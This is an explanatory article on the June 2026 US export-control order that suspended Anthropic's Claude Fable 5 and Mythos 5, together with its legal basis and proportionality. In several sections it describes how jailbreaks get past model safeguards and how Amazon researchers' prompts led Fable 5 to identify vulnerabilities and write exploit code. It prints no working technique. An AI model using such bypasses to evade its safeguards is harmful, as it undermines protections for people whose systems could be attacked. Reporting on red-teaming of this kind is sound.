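# Emergency government action on frontier AI models: untested procedures and their compliance burden

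## What powers did the US government have over new AI models before June 2026?

Emergency government action on AI is a state's use of its powers, at short notice, to restrict or stop an AI model that people already use. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current general capability and which only a few companies build. A prominent case began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The law firm Slaughter and May outlines the case in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, citing the difficulty of checking nationality in real time. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days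 later, though non-US organisations still could not use Mythos 5.

When the US government sent the letter (the June order), it had no general power to approve or block an AI model. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier, but it provided for a voluntary scheme that officials had not yet built. The binding tool available was export control law, which was developed to govern goods and technology crossing borders.

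### How a hosted model reaches its users

A large AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which developers produce through months of training on specialised chips. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies let anyone download the file, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models but keep the weights on servers they own or rent. These are called hosted models.

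With a hosted model, a user's question travels over the internet to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and only the answer travels back. The user never holds any part of the model. There are three common routes to that data centre:

- The company's own website or app, where a person opens an account and types.
- A programming interface (API), through which another firm's software sends requests automatically and pays by volume. A firm that sells note-taking software to clinics might work this way.
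- A cloud reseller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from several developers to their own business customers, under their own contracts and billing.

The programming interface and the cloud resellers separate the developer from the end user. A doctor who dictates into the note-taking software may not know which model it uses, and the developer may know the software firm but nothing about the clinic.

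A company can withdraw a hosted model at any moment because every request goes to a server that the developer or its reseller controls. Engineers change a setting so that the servers refuse requests for that model, and they can restore service the same way. Customers don't have to return a product or install an update. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, published in the National Law Review, treats this control as the main structural difference between the leading American models, which their developers can cut off, and the leading Chinese ones, which anyone can download and host anywhere. An order to a developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, so an emergency stop like the one in June is practical only for hosted models.

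The switch is also fairly coarse. A company can easily turn off one model or one account, but sorting users more finely depends on what it knows about them.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

A frontier model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find it for someone who wants to break in. Developers try to allow the first use and prevent the second with training, filters and monitoring, together called safeguards. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, do much of the filtering by checking requests and answers and blocking those they flag as dangerous. Staff and software also watch for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the accounts responsible.

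A classifier set to block anything faintly suspicious will block legitimate requests from security researchers and chemistry students, while a looser one lets more harmful requests through. The developer chooses how strict to make it, and with a hosted model can change that setting later without customers having to do anything. So there is usually an option between leaving a model as it is and switching it off, although a new filter takes time to build and test.

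A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of task that the model would normally refuse and leaves its other refusals in place. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviour, such as help with cyberattacks in general. How worrying a jailbreak is depends a good deal on its breadth, but also on what it unlocks. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks something very dangerous is more worrying than a universal one that unlocks only what a search engine already offers.

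The label can become part of a dispute. In June, Anthropic objected to the recall of one of its own widely used commercial models over what it called a "narrow potential jailbreak", Just Security reported in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Executive Order 14409

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department was to collect the results of developers' red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models before and after public release. NIST houses the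 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for telling the public about the testing.

The administration nearly issued a new order in May 2026 but withdrew it out of concern that it would hold back innovation. According to Slaughter and May, the draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final version cut that to 30 to meet industry's objections. Tech Policy Press noted that some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve a new drug before it can be sold, but Trump did not sign an order requiring such approval.

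On 2 June the president signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers, and it also provides for a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3, which covers new models, gave three departments 60 days to produce two things. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

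One was a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models crossed it, after consulting other officials. Slaughter and May point out that a developer may have little idea where the threshold lies, because the tests are secret. The order itself does not define the term, so on 2 June nobody could say which models it covered.

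The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The Congressional Research Service gives operators of critical infrastructure as an example.

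The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although summaries often describe them as a period before public release. Those partners would normally get the model before the public does, so government experts could see it well ahead of its launch if the developer agreed.

No developer had to agree to the tests. Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 can be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order allowed an official who disliked the test results only to warn the company or try to persuade it.

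However, the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5(a) leaves unchanged the powers that other laws give to agencies, including export control. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, but did not prevent it from acting under a different statute.

The Congressional Research Service saw several weaknesses in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The more basic problem in June 2026 was that the framework was not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the June order. On 12 June, officials therefore had no agreed threshold and no procedure to follow when somebody reported a flaw in a model already on sale.

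### Export control and the other binding tools

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign country or person. Exporting without a required licence is illegal.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, traces the present export control system to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorised the president to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Commerce Department (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department keeps a list of controlled items, decides which exports need a licence, and investigates violations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. The rules can also apply inside the United States, because the law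 treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

This power is stronger and faster than the voluntary framework, but it is less clear how well it fits a hosted model. When a user in Paris sends a question to a server in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia. The department had earlier advised that a firm providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, since it ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that guidance widely cited and generally applicable to cloud computing. The guidance does not settle the question for hosted models, because it concerned rented computing power and a conversation with an AI model is a somewhat different service. But a company reading it in early 2026 had some reason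 to think that answering foreigners' questions did not count as exporting.

The Commerce Department had tried once to bring frontier models under export control by an ordinary published rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips but also required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models abroad. Companies were to comply with the rule's main requirements from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department's new leadership announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its under secretary had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and that a formal regulation would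 follow.

The department did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, although many accounts date the rescission to May 2025. The repeal was part of a wider regulation on chips and data centres, which The Legal 500 covers in *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). On 12 May 2026, a month before the June order, GAO found that the department had taken none of the steps a formal repeal requires and that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which federal law required the department to submit to Congress.

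In June 2026, the government's one published rule on model weights was on the books, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. Even with full enforcement, the rule might have had little effect on hosted models, because it controlled the transfer of weights, and users of a hosted model don't receive its weights.

The government's other powers were weaker or served other purposes. Prosecutors could charge people who used AI to break into computers, and in Executive Order 14409 Trump told the attorney general to give such cases priority. But prosecution came only after the misuse and did not restrict the model itself. The government could also negotiate terms as a customer. In a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the security agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no supplier could disable an AI system on which their missions depend.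 This gave the agencies some control over the models they bought, but no authority over anyone else's access.

Several states had AI laws, but Slaughter and May found no comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI. Members of Congress had proposed mandatory testing of certain models before release, but none of the proposals that the Congressional Research Service listed in July 2026 had become law.

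### Compliance burden and proportionality

Each of these powers imposes a compliance burden, which is everything people spend or lose when a rule is obeyed. This includes lawyers' fees, staff time, and the loss of services that the rule was never aimed at.

A measure is proportionate if it serves its aim, is no broader than the aim requires, and imposes a burden smaller than the harm it prevents. Courts in Canada and much of Europe apply versions of this test to government action, and it is a useful standard even where courts don't apply it.

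Suppose a gas engineer finds a leak in one flat in a block of forty. Closing the basement valve would stop the leak but cut off the whole block. Whether that is broader than necessary depends on which valves the builder fitted years earlier. If each flat has its own valve, she should close just one. If the block has only the basement valve, cutting off all forty households is the narrowest measure that works. She must still weigh the disruption against the danger. Preventing a possible explosion easily justifies one cold night for the other thirty-nine households, who bear most of the compliance burden. It may not justify three weeks without heating if the leak is very small and a repair would take an hour.

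## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

### Testing and release

In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing a model called Mythos with a small group of organisations. It said the model was too good at finding software flaws for a wider release. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, the organisations used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. The programme grew from 12 American partners to about 50, and the administration then approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

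The next expansion damaged trust. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more organisations, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before Amazon reported any flaw in it.

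On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. When users asked it about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

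By then, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow ones, and it kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate any they found.

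A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the 9 June date several times and that officials had not objected. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, reprinted from the Financial Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. This approval must have been informal, since the department had no general power to approve or refuse a model. But the article also reports that officials had had access to Mythos for several weeks, and that several had raised concerns that attackers could use it against critical infrastructure such as the financial system.

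### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and found prompts that got past some of its safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

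Herrera and Nolan's sources say the report reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned what his researchers had found during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

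Other reports differ on the details. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the warning was less accidental than Herrera and Nolan's sources suggest. Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

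### The calls and the letter of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without elaborating, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

According to the Anthropic source's timings, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the Commerce Department's order arrived. On those timings, they were not a deadline for obeying the order, though some reports give that impression.

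Chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued by phone that the bypass was simple, that people could do the same with other models, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic says it received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

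The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to American citizens. Anthropic said it could not sort its users this way, so it switched off both models worldwide and left its other models running. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

### From deadlock to release

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

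Officials described different conditions for lifting the order, which may have been part of the difficulty. On Saturday David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and a US official told the Financial Times much the same. Another official had told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. According to press accounts, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could fix one jailbreak, but it couldn't harden the government's systems, and many security experts think no developer can currently build unbreakable safeguards.

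In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the later talks. Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz.

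On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic did not need a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions qualified, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

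A Commerce Department spokesman presented the pace as an achievement, saying that in two weeks the department had worked to protect both American security and the country's lead in AI.

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on Tuesday 30 June. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sets out the terms:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and report them to the government.
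- It would work with officials on how to release its current and future models.
- It would disclose any malicious activity involving Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
- The department could bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. The executive order of 2 June had ruled out requiring such approval under its own scheme.

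Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's website, apps and API on Wednesday 1 July. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for those companies to restore it. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence either, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for partners outside the approved American group.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, reporters could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The company described its changes four days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5*:

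- It trained a new classifier, working closely with the government, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops it in more than 99% of cases. The user sees a notice, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.
- It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.
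- It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the fix still disrupts work for some Fable 5 users.

Anthropic made four promises about its future dealings with the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
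- The company will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It will also share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

It is unclear how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it says the list combines that work with new proposals. The classifier is the clearest result of the dispute. The order also gave the government a way to enforce Anthropic's commitments on reporting and releases, since Lutnick could reimpose controls if the company broke them.

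Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

### Did Anthropic refuse a reasonable request?

Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account from the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote (quoted in New Kerala, 2026), and the administration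 then issued the order "reluctantly".

Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, in which he says he is relating what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. He does not claim in that opening that he was on the calls.

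Other officials supported parts of his account, telling Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic did not say in its statements of 12 and 30 June whether officials had already asked it to act when the letter arrived. Its side of the story comes from unnamed sources. One told Nolan that the company had received no communication about a national security threat before it got 90 minutes to withdraw the model. That is hard to reconcile with the hours of talks early on Friday. The talks may have dealt only with the jailbreak, and officials may have first called it a national security threat at 1 pm, but no published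 account confirms this.

Still, both sides agree that officials wanted the models offline on Friday and that Anthropic kept them running until the letter came. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. So the evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw it is fairly strong.

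The evidence that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is weaker. Security experts told the Financial Times that this kind of repair would take weeks of research, and Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order. Nobody could have built one in 90 minutes, so Friday afternoon's request to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a request to withdraw it.

Whether that request was reasonable depends mostly on how dangerous the flaw was. The government could argue that a pause of a few days was a small burden while engineers investigated a flaw that might help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

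### How much evidence did the company see?

Anthropic complained on 12 June that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. It said in the same statement that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to an outside specialist, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had told Axios by Saturday that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings.

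So the company knew what Amazon's researchers had done, but it says it did not know why officials considered the result so serious or whether they had other information.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access. Accounts of that report differ. Nolan says the White House suspected the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware says it suspected the group had reached Mythos and might copy the model's abilities. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

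If both the report and the reply are accurate, Anthropic spent Friday contesting Amazon's findings without being told that officials had a further concern. Anthropic could not investigate or answer a suspicion it had not heard, though governments often have good reason to protect intelligence. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they had given the company the facts and a chance to respond.

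### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in court with the government over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts, and governments had historically reserved it for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March under two separate laws.

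Anthropic challenged both designations, with mixed results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a military procurement law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems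 and contracts, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

Sacks said that anyone who linked the June order to these earlier disputes was wrong. Hegseth made that harder to accept when he posted after the order that his department had already thrown Anthropic out of its building, and that "every passing day" proved it right. His post shows that he welcomed the order, but not that the disputes caused it.

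Several facts support the government's explanation. The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which had no obvious interest in harming a company it partly owned. The Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to US officials and company executives. The Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon kept defending its designation in court.

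The NSA's reported push for export controls before the launch suggests that the security agencies had their own concerns about the spread of Mythos to foreign organisations. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so those concerns may not be fully independent of the contract dispute.

The courts have not settled the matter either, because neither case was about the June order. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the government's actions in February and March. The appeals court reviewed the same dispute under a different law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public views on AI safety, had prompted the designation. The dispute more plausibly contributed by leaving the two sides with little trust in each other when they had to reach an agreement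 within hours. Herrera and Nolan report that it had deepened hostility towards Anthropic among Trump's technology advisers.

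## Was the order lawful, and what checks did it pass through?

No court has ruled on whether the June order was lawful. The Commerce Department can restrict exports at very short notice, and it could plausibly control software that finds and exploits security flaws. The main doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used a model that stayed on its servers. The department's guidance before June suggested that such use was not an export. Officials also issued the order without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

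### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually creates a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. With an "is informed" letter it can impose one privately on a single company. In June the procedure was roughly this:

1. Officials decided that there was an unacceptable risk of the two models reaching certain foreign military-intelligence services.
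2. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, naming the models and the kinds of transfer that now needed a licence.
3. Anthropic could stop those transfers or apply for a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a repost of a trade-press article, it had to apply through the bureau's online system and mention the letter.
4. If Anthropic applied, the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review the application.
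5. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter.

The review in step 4 would happen only if the company applied for a licence. Lutnick partly lifted the requirement on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June, both times by letter. A restriction like this can therefore be imposed, narrowed and lifted without any other department reviewing a licence application.

Public rulemaking is more open, and it isn't always slower. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips by companies based in China and other restricted countries. The bureau filed it for public inspection on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public could comment for 60 days after that, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*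 (2026). But every affected company could read the rule, which specified how much computing power triggered the licence requirement. Lutnick's letter contained no such threshold for other AI developers to check their models against.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. But the government had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model, he says. The difference matters because a chip seller ships a physical product to a particular buyer, usually in a known country, whereas Anthropic ran a service that people could reach from most of the world, often through another company's software.

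### The two laws behind the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared foreign military intelligence users could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported in News Times that he didn't explain the restrictions. Both reports can be true if he named the risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence for it. The law firm Mayer Brown questions much of the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but accepts that the models' reported offensive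 abilities gave the finding of this risk a factual basis in the public record.

The order went far beyond the listed countries by requiring Anthropic to have a licence to serve any "foreign person", which under the regulations includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never before been used to impose a worldwide requirement regardless of the user's country or purpose.

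The government's best answer is probably that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct use. An intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, and Anthropic may not notice, so a control limited to China and Russia might have achieved very little. This argument works for customers Anthropic couldn't identify, but much less well for its own foreign employees, whom it knew by name. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

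The other provision is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The provision seems a better fit for a new AI model, and lawyers who describe it don't mention a list of target countries.

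Section 4817 may also require more procedure. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June read the statute as requiring consultation between agencies and a public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether he had done this and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Section 744.22 allows a sudden private letter but targets particular countries. Section 4817 may reach further, but if the members are right, it doesn't allow the department to act so abruptly. Nobody has established whether officials can combine the speed of section 744.22 with the breadth of section 4817.

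Both provisions also assume the department is controlling something the export rules cover. Those rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick didn't identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. The firm also says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition contains the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI.

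### Does a reply to a prompt count as an export?

Suppose a French engineer asks Fable 5 to check a program for security flaws. If she is in Lyon, the department can require a licence only if Anthropic sends something controlled out of the United States. If she is in Boston on a work visa, the department can require one only if Anthropic "releases" controlled technology or source code to her, which would be a deemed export to France. In both places she types a question and reads an answer, so the government has to identify what she received that was controlled.

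Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, but the engineer never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and he warns that it might shut out some of the researchers who could fix the flaw. The government's argument is strong for this small group but doesn't extend to customers.

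The answer on her screen is a more promising candidate. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable 5 writes working attack code for her, that text might itself be controlled technology, as information necessary to use or develop cyberattack tools that the export rules cover. Release would not be in dispute, since she has received the text.

Most answers are nothing like that, but Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole and didn't list any dangerous category of answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that answers the model hasn't written don't exist yet, so a ban on access controls only the possibility of receiving them. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release.

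Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a precautionary justification, that Anthropic's filters were not good enough to stop the dangerous answers. On this theory, the order's legality depends partly on the technical question of how much the jailbreak Amazon found actually unlocked.

The government could also argue that giving someone enough of a model's answers amounts to giving them the model. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to imitate it. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way. According to one disputed report, officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If they did, they would have had reason to worry about distillation.

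The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which is very hard for people to read. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly. Even so, under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of extracting source code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

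This is a good argument for the engineer when she is in Boston, but the object-code exception is part of the definition of deemed exports, so it doesn't directly help her in Lyon. Distillation is also a real risk if Anthropic's warnings are correct, but it takes an enormous number of questions. The risk is therefore a better reason to control accounts that send suspicious bulk traffic than to treat one person's question about one program as an export of the model.

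For users abroad, the strongest reply comes from the bureau's own guidance on cloud services. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and says the bureau's consistent position covers remote use of cloud-based software as well as rented computing power. Under that position, there is no export if the customer gets no technology or source code. That condition fits a hosted model quite closely. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the firm wrote at the end of June.

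Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a "plausible out". But it is hard to reconcile with the other arguments, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic can't easily claim to have distributed it to them. Mythos 5 fits the exemption even less well, since only selected partners could use it.

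In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export attorney calls the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible when the facts about a jailbreak are uncertain, but it assumes that there was a deemed export to stop, and urgency doesn't give an agency powers it lacks under the law.

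The department might instead have used 0Y521, a holding category in the control list that Mayer Brown points to. BIS could have published a control there with technical criteria once it knew which abilities it wanted to restrict. Developers would then have known whether the control applied to them, although BIS would still have had to show that remote access is an export.

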